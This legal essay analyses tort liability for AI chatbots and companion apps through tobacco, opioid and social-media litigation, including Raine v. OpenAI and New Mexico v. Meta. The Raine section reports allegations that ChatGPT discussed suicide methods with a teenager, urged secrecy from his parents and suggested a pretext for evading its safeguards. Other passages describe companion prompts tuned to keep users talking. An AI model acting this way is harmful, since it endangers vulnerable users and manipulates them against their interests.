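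In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. The judges thought the death was unforeseeable, and noted that a recording made years earlier did not interact with particular listeners or urge them to act in real time. Because a chatbot does interact with a particular person, families could argue that their cases are different.

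To prove foreseeability, families can use evidence about users in general or about the person who died. OpenAI's estimate of how many users may be planning suicide is good general evidence, but the company published it only in October 2025, after several of the deaths. The Raines have more specific evidence, alleging that OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. A long record of distress makes a death easier to foresee, but it also makes it easier for the company to blame the death on an illness that began before the person started using the app.

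### A worked example: 18 months with a companion

Suppose the divorced man sues in California after 18 months of nightly use. After his wife left but before he installed the app, he scored 6 out of 27 on a questionnaire doctors use for depression. He now scores 9, which is still in the mild range. He used to see six friends, but he has lost touch with four and no longer meets the other two. These figures are invented.

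The user's best evidence is in the chat log. He typed "goodnight" on 400 nights. On 300 of them, the companion asked him to stay, and he talked for another 50 minutes on average. On the other 100, it said goodnight, and he left after an average of 10 minutes. If the software chose the nights at random, its requests kept him talking about 40 minutes longer each time, or 200 hours in total. If it asked only when he seemed reluctant to leave, some of that difference would have existed without the requests.

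The man needs more evidence to link the companion to his depression. An expert could testify that heavy use can cause dependence and low mood. A friend could describe the cancelled dinners. The man could also show that his mood improved during a two-week holiday without the app and worsened again when he resumed using it.

The developer's lawyers would start with the divorce, reading out messages from his first week in which he says he has been avoiding his friends because they were his wife's friends too. They would point out that the companion told him 15 times to call somebody. Their expert would cite the tiny effect of heavy use in the year-long Character.AI survey and add that doctors usually look for a change of about five points on this questionnaire before calling it meaningful.

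A rough calculation shows how strong the individual evidence must be. If the jury accepts a relative risk of 1.3, which is generous given the present research, the odds that the companion caused the man's decline start at 30 to 100. Holidays cheer up other people too, so suppose that an improvement on holiday is only twice as likely if the companion was to blame. The odds then rise to 60 to 100, or a probability of 38 percent. If he also dropped his friends only after his use increased, according to the log, and this too is twice as likely if the companion was to blame, the odds become 120 to 100 and he wins narrowly, at 55 percent. But the messages from his first week suggest that he was already avoiding his friends, and without the evidence about his friends he stays at 38 percent and loses.

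His claim is weaker than Kaley's in most respects:

| | K.G.M. | The divorced man |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first use | 6 (YouTube) and 9 (Instagram) | Adult |
| Injury | Social phobia, body dysmorphia, depression, suicidal thoughts | Mild depression that became slightly worse, lost friends |
| Main rival explanation | Family conflict, abuse and bullying | A divorce shortly before he installed the app |
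| Who might have acted on a warning | Her mother, who said she would not have given her a phone | Only the man himself |
| Research on the product | Many studies over several years | Short trials and one year-long survey |
| Record of use | Company totals and her own memory | A complete log |

A jury is also likely to sympathize more with a child than with an adult who knew he was talking to software, even before it considers whether the adult's own choices should reduce the award.

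The log is the clearest evidence that he lost 200 hours, but courts almost never compensate lost time, so it does not solve these problems. The developer would owe damages only for the part of his depression that it caused or made worse, which is at most three points on the questionnaire. The companies' psychiatrist in Kaley's case charged $1,000 an hour. At that rate, 50 hours of an expert's time would cost the man $50,000, which may well be more than he could win.

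## Answering the defence that the user chose the risk

The divorced man chose to download a companion and always knew that it was software. A developer can use those facts to argue assumption of risk, misuse and comparative fault. Cigarette companies made similar arguments for decades and almost never lost, so the smokers' lawsuits are the best available test of these defences.

### Assumption of risk, misuse and comparative fault

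Under the defence of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly accepts a danger may lose the right to sue over it. The California Supreme Court split this defence into two kinds in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), after a woman hurt in a game of touch football sued another player. If the danger is inherent in the activity, the other participants have no duty to remove it and the claim fails. If the defendant did have a duty, and the plaintiff knew of the danger but went ahead anyway, the jury only reduces the award.

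Under *Knight*, a defendant also must not add to the dangers inherent in an activity. A ski resort can leave bumps on its slopes but must keep its towropes working. A developer could argue that growing fond of a companion is inherent in having one. The companion's requests that the man stay when he says goodnight are more like a faulty towrope, because a companion can offer company without them. California courts have mostly applied the complete version of the defence to sport and active recreation, and may not extend it to conversation.

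Misuse is a narrow defence. Under California's standard jury instruction, the company must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Showing that the user broke a printed rule isn't enough, because a company can expect some users to break it, just as a ladder company can expect some customers to stand on the top step after being told not to.

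Comparative fault is the defence most likely to cost a companion user money. The jury gives each side a percentage of the blame, and the plaintiff receives:

Payment = damages × (1 − plaintiff's share of fault)

California lets plaintiffs recover something however large their share is, and since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) it has applied the same reduction to strict liability. Most states pay nothing to a plaintiff who is more than half to blame, and some draw the line at exactly half. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still bar most negligence claims by anyone who was at fault at all. If the divorced man's damages for negligence are $40,000, he would receive:

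| His share of fault | California | State with a bar above 50% | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 20% | $32,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $16,000 | $0 | $0 |

Every one of these sums is smaller than the $50,000 that his expert might charge.

### Forty years of defeats for smokers

Smokers first sued tobacco companies in 1954. Otto Pritchard, a Pittsburgh carpenter with lung cancer, got further than most. In 1962 a jury found that smoking had helped cause his cancer, but also that he had assumed the risk. An appeal court ordered a new trial, and he later dropped the case. Other juries decided that the companies could not have foreseen the danger. The companies were arguing that the risk was obvious enough for Pritchard to have accepted it, while publicly denying that anyone had proved it existed.

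The law then became less favourable to smokers. In 1965 the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts said that good tobacco was "not unreasonably dangerous merely because the effects of smoking may be harmful". From 1966 every American cigarette packet carried a warning, which let the companies argue that anyone who kept smoking had chosen the risk.

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey started smoking at 16, in 1942, and sued Liggett and two other companies in 1983 after developing lung cancer. She died the next year, and her husband continued the case. The companies portrayed her as an intelligent woman who knew the risks and enjoyed smoking. In 1988 the jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but assigned Cipollone 80 percent of the responsibility. New Jersey bars plaintiffs who are more than half to blame from recovering damages, so her husband received nothing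 for the failure to warn. The jury still awarded him $400,000 because Liggett's early advertising, including a slogan that called its filters "just what the doctor ordered", had made promises about safety.

The award in *Cipollone v. Liggett* was the first by any jury against a cigarette company, and an appeal court threw it out in 1990. In 1992, the Supreme Court barred claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, because federal law already dictated the wording, but it allowed claims for fraud and broken promises. The family gave up later that year, after nine years of litigation, rather than pay for a second trial.

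Part of the tobacco companies' strategy was to make lawsuits expensive for plaintiffs. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money. By one widely repeated count, individuals filed about 800 claims between 1954 and 1994 and won two verdicts, but appeal courts reversed both. The law professor Robert Rabin, in *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (1992), attributed much of the failure to jurors' belief in personal responsibility, which led them to judge the smoker's character as much as the company's.

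### What the documents changed

In 1994 thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson became public after a paralegal secretly copied them. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. Shortly before the pages became public, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Lawsuits by state governments, which the largest companies settled in 1998, led to the release of millions more pages.

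The papers weakened the argument from free choice because a free choice depends on information and the ability to change one's mind. If a company hid what it knew, the smoker knew less than the company did. If nicotine is addictive, someone who chose to start smoking at 16 was not choosing as freely at 40. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1988 that nicotine is addictive, but the memo showed that a manufacturer had known this 25 years earlier.

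Grady Carter, a retired air traffic controller in Florida, was the first smoker to benefit from the Brown & Williamson papers. A Jacksonville jury saw some of them in 1996 and awarded him $750,000. An appeal court reversed the verdict, Florida's supreme court restored it, and Carter was paid in 2001, 47 years after the first tobacco suits. But in 1997 Carter's lawyer lost a case for the family of Jean Connor, who had died of lung cancer at 49, even though he showed another Jacksonville jury many of the papers.

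Florida also produced the only large group of individual smokers' trials. Howard Engle, a Miami Beach paediatrician, led a class action in 1994 for Florida smokers with diseases caused by their addiction to cigarettes. A jury found against the companies and in 2000 awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. In *Engle v. Liggett* (2006), the state's supreme court cancelled that award and broke up the class, because each smoker's addiction, illness and share of fault was different. However, it let former class members who sued within a year rely on several of the jury's findings:

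- Nicotine in cigarettes is addictive, and smoking causes lung cancer and other listed diseases.
- The companies were negligent and sold defective cigarettes.
- They concealed information about the health effects and addictiveness of smoking.

About 8,000 people or families sued in time. They no longer had to pay to prove what the companies had done, but each still had to prove that the smoker was addicted and that the addiction had caused a listed disease.

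Juries in the *Engle* tobacco cases often blamed both sides. In the first trial, in 2009, the jury valued the loss to Stuart Hess's widow at $3 million but assigned him 58 percent of the fault, which reduced her compensation to $1.26 million before punitive damages. Under a law that Florida passed in 2023, a share that large would defeat a new negligence claim entirely. According to Philip Morris's reports to investors, plaintiffs have won about three in five of the *Engle* trials against it that reached a verdict.

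Proof of concealment can stop a court from reducing compensation because of the user's own fault. Florida's supreme court held in *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds* (2017) that a smoker's carelessness does not reduce compensation when the jury finds that the company intentionally deceived smokers. California courts also generally refuse to reduce awards for intentional wrongs. But in 2022 the Florida court made concealment harder to prove by requiring evidence that the smoker had relied on a misleading statement.

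A procedure like the one in *Engle* would suit companion users better than bellwether trials do, since thousands of them could rely on the same findings about a memory function or a farewell prompt. But in Florida, a smoker who was addicted but healthy could not use the *Engle* findings. Courts treated addiction as a cause of injury, not as an injury in itself, and they are now treating dependence on chatbots in much the same way.

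### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 and lived in California with his parents and three siblings. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish, then asked it about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. That autumn he asked it why he felt lonely and bored but not sad. His dog and grandmother had recently died.

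According to his parents, ChatGPT offered to explore his feelings and did not suggest that he see a professional. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was "still your friend". His use rose from under an hour a day in December to an average of 3.7 hours a day in March. ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and that he called it his "primary lifeline".

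The parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and gave him information about methods. They say it continued the conversation after he showed it injuries from earlier attempts. When he wrote that he wanted somebody to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the matter between them. They say it also offered to draft a note to his parents. He died on 11 April 2025.

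Adam's parents attribute this to deliberate choices. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. In February 2025, two months before he died, the company removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to "take extra care". The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

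In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, citing Adam's statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product (Carrier Management, 2025). It also argued that his misuse had "caused or contributed to" any harm (quoted in Futurism). *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports two of the alleged breaches of OpenAI's terms, that he lacked parental consent and that he got around ChatGPT's protective measures. According to Particle News, the terms also barred users from asking about self-harm and from treating ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, and OpenAI's defences include comparative fault.

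OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to answer many of Adam's questions and "repeatedly (more than 100 times)" directed him to people or services that could help, a phrase AEI quotes from the company's answer to the lawsuit. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the parents of quoting selected chats that need more context. It filed the transcripts under seal, but the family chose to keep only part of them secret.

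The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts, including the rushed launch, the changed rules and ChatGPT's advice to Adam against telling his parents. He also said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

Edelson's argument about misuse is stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI rated its app as suitable for young teenagers, so it could foresee that a 16-year-old would use it, with or without permission. OpenAI's terms forbade Adam to raise self-harm, but its rulebook instructed the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when users talked about their mental health. Evidence that he evaded safeguards is more useful to OpenAI, though The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had suggested the pretext he used.

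The earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious point about causation, and the Raines' own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since about age 11. But they are not evidence of fault, because being ill is not careless. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because preventing that was part of the hospital's job. OpenAI would reply that the same reasoning doesn't apply to it because it is not a hospital. None of the Raines' seven counts alleges an intentional tort, so if a California jury assigned Adam a share of the fault, that share would probably reduce their award.

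The order that added the case to the coordinated proceeding also barred motions about evidence until a permanent judge took over. At the start of December 2026, the case did not appear to have gone to trial or produced a ruling on the misuse defence.

### Minors, adults and people who were misled

The original request for coordination involves the deaths of two minors, aged 16 and 17, and three adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The defence is much weaker against the minors. California compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. In K.G.M.'s social media case, the jury divided all responsibility between Meta and YouTube and assigned none to her or her mother. A developer can still blame parents for poor supervision, which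 could reduce the parents' own award for their child's death.

Many adults who are dependent on AI companions will have started using them as children. Someone who becomes attached to a companion at 15 and sues at 25 could argue, as smokers did, that she made the important choice before she was an adult. The developer would respond that she could have stopped at any time in those ten years.

For adults, the defence depends heavily on what the user wanted. Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether his mathematics was real, so he did not choose to be deceived. OpenAI could cite its term about not relying on the answers, but it would struggle to blame users for relying on ChatGPT if it advertised the product as reliable. The eight state attorneys general who sued in October accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", as Bernard and Hendrix report.

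The divorced man is a harder case because he wanted company and got it. He accepted the risk that he would grow fond of the companion and miss it. But if the developer never told him that it had tuned prompts to keep him from leaving, he did not knowingly accept those prompts. His argument that he was not at fault is therefore strongest for the early months. A jury would want to know why he continued after he noticed that he was losing his friends.

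The developer may add that the user could have switched on a time limit. Such tools help few people if they are off by default. In *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, Shahid (2026), a fellow at Tech Justice Law, cites testimony by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that the company had struggled to get teenagers to choose its "Take a Break" feature.

### Whether conversation undermines choice as nicotine does

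Nicotine acts directly on the brain, and most people who stop suddenly have withdrawal symptoms. US health surveys find that about two-thirds of adult smokers want to quit and about half try in a given year, but fewer than one in ten succeed. Those figures are strong evidence that many people smoke against their own wishes. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companions. Some users feel sad when a conversation ends, but that does not mean that they are addicted, since people also feel sad when a friend moves away.

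A cigarette is the same for every smoker, but a companion can remember what made a particular user stay last time, so in this respect it could interfere with choice more. Shahid thinks tobacco is a poor comparison for social media because platforms collect data about each user and keep changing. Plaintiffs have not yet proved that developers use companions' memories to get users to stay.

Gambling may be a closer comparison than smoking, since neither gambling nor companion use involves a drug, and it is less encouraging for plaintiffs. In *Caesars Riverboat Casino v. Kephart* (2010), a woman who had lost $125,000 in one night said the casino had enticed her to gamble despite knowing she was a compulsive gambler. Indiana's supreme court held that she could not sue, relying partly on the state's detailed gambling rules, which let people ban themselves from casinos. Companion users have no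 such scheme, so a court could distinguish their cases. But the decision shows that a judge can accept that a compulsion is real and still hold the person responsible for it.

### The case for leaving adults free to choose

Suppose a widow of 80 who rarely leaves home talks to an AI companion for four hours a day. She has read the research, knows the companion feels nothing for her, and thinks these are the best hours of her day. She would be miserable without it, but she could have said the same of her husband. Depending on someone is a normal part of being close to them, and the law does not usually ask adults to justify their attachments. It also lets them risk their lives climbing mountains or withdraw from society into monasteries. A jury of strangers is poorly placed to decide that her evenings with the companion are worth less than evenings spent with other people.

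Liability could also lead the developer to withdraw a user's companion or make it colder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

Those protests are ambiguous, because people who were dependent on GPT-4o would have protested too, just as plenty of smokers defended cigarettes. A better test is whether users would choose the companion again after some time away from it and with full knowledge of how it works. The widow might well choose it again, but someone who has deleted the app six times and reinstalled it each night probably would not.

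The defence that the user chose the risk is very strong against a claim that a companion was too warm. It is much weaker against a claim that the companion used tricks to keep the user talking. A widow, for example, would lose nothing she values if her companion let her end the conversation when she said goodnight. The defence also does not justify developers hiding their research, because users can only make an informed choice if they know what the developers know.

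### What could take the place of the tobacco papers

The most useful records would show that a developer knew its users were struggling to stop and kept this from them. The results of any in-house trial of farewell prompts would show what the company knew about their effect, and staff messages might show why it kept using them. OpenAI has estimated how many users show heightened emotional attachment, so it has some way of measuring this. Plaintiffs will want to know when it began measuring, how the figure differed between models, and whether managers rejected any proposed fix because they thought it would reduce engagement.

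The social media cases have already produced internal documents of this kind. In filings made public in November 2025, a Meta researcher calls Instagram "a drug" and jokes that the staff are "basically pushers". The plaintiffs also described an internal project called Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. They say Meta ended the research and concealed the result, while Meta says the method was flawed. A similar study of an AI companion would be the best evidence a user with a mild injury could hope to find, because it would bear on both causation and concealment.

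OpenAI has so far been more open than the tobacco companies were. It published its safety report on GPT-4o and its trial with MIT, which makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the risk. But publication does little to show that users accepted the risk, because hardly anyone reads a safety report before using a chatbot.

The Raines allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. Lawyers use that phrase when they suspect something but cannot yet prove it.

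## Suing for harm spread across a population

Suppose a companion app has ten million users and does each of them $50 of harm, through a few nights of lost sleep and a neglected friendship. The total harm is $500 million, but no user has a claim worth filing. A California small-claims court charges $30 to file a claim of that size, and the user would still have to prove that the app caused the harm. If one user in 10,000 sued anyway and won, the developer would pay $50,000, or 0.01 percent of the total harm.

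Coordinated proceedings like the one in San Francisco don't solve this problem, because each user must still file and prove their own case. In a class action, a few people instead sue on behalf of everyone in the group. A government can also sue, claiming that the product is a public nuisance or that the company broke a consumer protection law.

### Class actions

A judge must certify a class before a few people can sue on behalf of the rest. When the class seeks damages, a federal judge must find that the questions its members share predominate over those that differ among them, and that a class action is better than other ways of resolving the dispute. Most states have a similar rule.

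Judges often refuse to certify a class action because the injuries differ. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a settlement on behalf of a huge class of people exposed to asbestos. Class members had encountered different products for different lengths of time, and some had cancer while others had no symptoms.

*Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996) is closer to the companion cases because the alleged injury was dependence itself. The lawyers wanted to represent every nicotine-dependent smoker in the United States. A federal appeal court refused to allow this because the trial judge had not explained how one jury could apply the laws of fifty states, or decide whether each smoker had relied on what the companies said. The appeal judges also thought the case lacked the most compelling reason for a class action, which is that each claim would cost more to bring than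 it is worth. A single smoker's claim could be worth a great deal.

By that reasoning, users who have each lost $50 need a class action more than the smokers did, but they would still struggle to get one. The divorced man and the 80-year-old widow might use the same app with the same farewell prompts, but he lost his friends while she spent the best hours of her day with it. A jury would need to hear about their lives to tell which of them the app had harmed. In federal court, every class member must also have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists, and the Supreme Court denied damages to about 6,300 of them because the agency had not sent their reports to anyone.

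Lawyers can avoid some of these differences by asking for refunds. If an app falsely advertised itself as good for lonely people, every subscriber arguably paid too much, whatever happened to them afterwards. The e-cigarette maker Juul agreed to pay $255 million to settle a class action by buyers who made this kind of argument, while people who blamed vaping for their injuries pursued separate claims. But because a refund depends on the price paid, people who used a free version get nothing, and subscribers get the same few dollars even if they lost all their friends.

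Bernard and Hendrix report that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on 13 October 2026 over its collection of children's data. That practice may have affected many children in much the same way, and the suit also avoids the question of psychological injury. Adults who accepted an arbitration clause may have given up the right to join any class.

### Public nuisance and the opioid cases

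A public nuisance interferes with a right that everyone shares, and traditional examples are blocking a road and fouling a river. Governments bring most of these claims, because a private person has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. A court can order the defendant to end the nuisance and pay for the clean-up, which lawyers call abatement. The theory suits diffuse harm because the government has to prove what happened to a community but does not have to identify which residents the defendant hurt.

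Thousands of state and local governments brought public nuisance claims against the companies that made, distributed and sold prescription opioids. They argued that the companies had misled doctors and ignored suspicious orders, and that whole communities had paid for the resulting addiction through their hospitals, police and foster care.

Oklahoma won the first trial of this kind in 2019, when a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment in November 2021, writing that Oklahoma courts had applied nuisance law to "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems". It also reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer does not control a product after selling it, and that the company could remain liable indefinitely.

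In Ohio, a federal judge ordered CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to pay two counties $650.6 million after a jury found that their pharmacies had helped create a nuisance. The Ohio Supreme Court undermined that award in December 2024 by holding that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims arising from the sale of a product. The decision depends on the wording of one statute, but it means that plaintiffs suing over AI companions in Ohio would gain a strict liability claim and probably lose any nuisance claim if they proved that a chatbot is a product.

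A more recent decision favoured the local governments. In October 2025, the federal appeal court for West Virginia and neighbouring states revived a suit by the city of Huntington and the surrounding county against three distributors, which had shipped about 81 million opioid pills to the area over eight years. West Virginia's highest court had declined to decide whether nuisance law covered such a claim, so the federal judges had to predict how it would rule, and they concluded that it would allow the claim.

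Despite this mixed record, the opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion. Johnson & Johnson and three distributors account for $26 billion, the three pharmacy chains for about $14 billion, Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family, for up to $7.4 billion, and the drug makers Teva and Allergan for up to $6.6 billion. A company that expects to win most of its appeals may still settle if thousands of governments are suing it and each loss could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

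### The public right a companion could invade

Two of the Oklahoma court's objections, lack of control and perpetual liability, are weak against a chatbot. A drug maker loses control of a pill after selling it, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and replaced a sycophantic version within days. Because a developer can change its chatbot at any time, it also has a simple way to avoid perpetual liability.

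It is hard to identify a public right that an AI companion violates. In 2008, Rhode Island's supreme court rejected a public nuisance claim against the makers of lead paint, reasoning that many private injuries do not add up to an injury to a public right. A court that agreed would treat slight unhappiness among ten million companion users as a collection of private injuries.

A government would have a stronger case if it based its claim on harm to services that everyone uses. If many teenagers talk to companions until 3 a.m., their teachers have to cope with them the next day, and their classmates get less of the teachers' attention. But the government would have to show that companions, rather than phones in general, caused this.

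A more ambitious argument is that friendship between people is something a community shares. When the divorced man withdrew, his friends lost his company. If one adult in twenty withdrew as he did, choirs and football clubs would shrink, and people who had never used a companion would become lonelier. No individual suit against a developer could compensate those people. But television and long commutes may have had similar effects, and nobody has a legal right to other people's company. Most judges would probably call this a policy problem.

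### The tobacco settlement of 1998

States can also sue to recover their own spending. From 1994, they sued cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Many individual smokers had lost their cases to the defence that they had chosen to smoke, but this defence was weaker against the states, which had paid for the treatment without making that choice.

In November 1998, 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories settled with the four largest tobacco companies for about $206 billion over the first 25 years and annual payments after that. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies promised not to target children and to stop using cartoon characters, most billboards, branded clothing and paid product placement in films.

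The tobacco settlement let states spend the money as they liked, and they have spent only a small part of it on preventing smoking. The $26 billion opioid settlement was stricter and required states and local governments to use at least 85 percent of the money they received to address the opioid crisis.

The cigarette companies also worried that rivals who had not signed the settlement would undercut them. If the signers lost market share, their payments to a state could fall, unless the state passed and enforced a law making the other companies set money aside for future claims. Each state therefore had a financial reason to regulate the signers' competitors.

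### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's suit against Meta combined a consumer protection claim with a nuisance claim. To avoid Section 230, the state based both on Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice. A jury heard the consumer protection claim from February to March 2026, and Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May.

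A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used Meta's platform because the company had not properly informed them of its risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They did not have to find that any of these people had become ill. Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

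In the nuisance phase, the state had to prove harm, but only to the population as a whole. Its expert Zachary Ward analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's schoolchildren, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health concern, he attributed 21 percent of cases to social media.

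Together, these estimates imply that nearly half of the state's children in that age group had at least one concern, so the category must include many mild problems. For a randomly chosen child with a concern, there would be only about a 21 percent chance that social media caused it, far below the 50 percent she would need to win her own case on statistics alone. The state could use the same figure as evidence of a crisis. This is the clearest example so far of a court acting on harm that few of those affected could have proved.

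Ward's estimates rely on a survey taken at one time, which cannot rule out that unhappy children may turn to social media. They also cover all social media, not just Meta's platforms. Judge Biedscheid acknowledged that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and others shared responsibility, and that abuse, neglect and poor neighbourhoods put New Mexico's children at particular risk. He still found on 6 August that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a crisis in teenagers' mental health.

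He compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* recounts that he also relied on the rule that a defendant is liable for the full harm it causes, even if the victim was unusually fragile. He applied that rule to a whole state, so its teenagers' other troubles did not excuse Meta. A court could use the same reasoning to reject a developer's argument that its users were lonely before they found an AI companion.

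The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, which Meta argued exceeded his authority, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*. He also ordered better age checks, warnings, hidden "like" counts, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. An expert had testified that children could have sexualised conversations with those chatbots, so the case was partly about AI companions.

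The judge did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations. Other companies use them too, and he thought restricting only Meta would harm it, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The order protects children only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features. Meta said it would appeal.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute objects to the order on free-speech grounds. His *Lessons from New Mexico* (2026) warns against letting states use nuisance law to have judges redesign services that consist of speech. His objection is strongest against the time limit, which restricts how much lawful material a teenager can see, and weaker against the fund. It would be even stronger if a judge limited the widow's conversations with her companion, since she is an adult and the conversations may do her no harm.

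### Meta's settlement and TikTok's deal with Alabama

On 18 August 2026, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland. They accused it of misrepresenting the risks of social media to teenagers, and other states accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while denying the allegations.

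Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $12 billion of it guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). For teenagers, it must limit access and notifications at night, hide "like" counts by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a non-personalised feed. It must also limit their daily time on its apps and interrupt long sessions with prompts to pause. Within a year, it must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy.

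Meta pays the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap agree to similar restrictions and comparable payments. In that case, it will also extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. Meta (2026) justified this by saying that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. This condition addresses the problem that led Judge Biedscheid not to restrict endless scrolling, because no company has to impose the strictest limits while its competitors still allow use all night.

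The law professor Daphne Keller objects to the method in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026). She describes it as a bounty that a company pays officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent. The tobacco settlement is a partial precedent, though under it states risked smaller payments and were not offered larger ones.

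TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later gives the state a different incentive. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Because more than 60 percent of the money depends on those settlements, Alabama has a reason to persuade other states to settle, although Keller thinks TikTok's promises about its product are weaker than Meta's. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced $117.1 million from the Meta settlement.

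Three states stayed out of the multistate agreement with Meta. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion. New Mexico had its own judgment, and Florida kept litigating and accused the others of settling for "peanuts". Suits by individuals and school districts also continue, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes.

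### Enforcement, free speech and age checks

Critics doubt that the Meta settlement will change enough. Jennifer King, a researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not address endless scrolling. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said it relies too much on parents. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but Meta does not have to follow most of the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, whose members have worked on online safety, pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

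Defenders reply that the auditor can see internal documents and raw data and report directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. Meta also accepted a ban on further deceptive statements about its safety features, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

The parties framed the agreement as a consent judgment, which a state can enforce as a court order once the judge enters it. A tobacco case offers some support for this approach. In 2002, a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for breaching the 1998 tobacco settlement by advertising in magazines with many teenage readers. An appeals court agreed that the company had breached the settlement but ordered the judge to reconsider the amount. Anyone could count those advertisements because the magazines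 were public, but outsiders will find it much harder to check how Meta's software treats teenagers at night.

Keller objects on free-speech grounds that states are using private deals to get results that the First Amendment would prevent them from imposing by law. Tobacco advertising shows how this can happen. The largest cigarette companies gave up most billboards by agreement in 1998. Three years later, in *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly*, the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds, partly because it violated the First Amendment.

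A company can choose to give up its own rights, and Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, accordingly treats the agreement as a voluntary compromise. But Meta's teenage users have a right to receive speech, and nobody consulted them about the agreement. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the judge must consider whether the agreement is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy. She can consider the users' interests under that test, though she hears mainly from parties who all want her approval.

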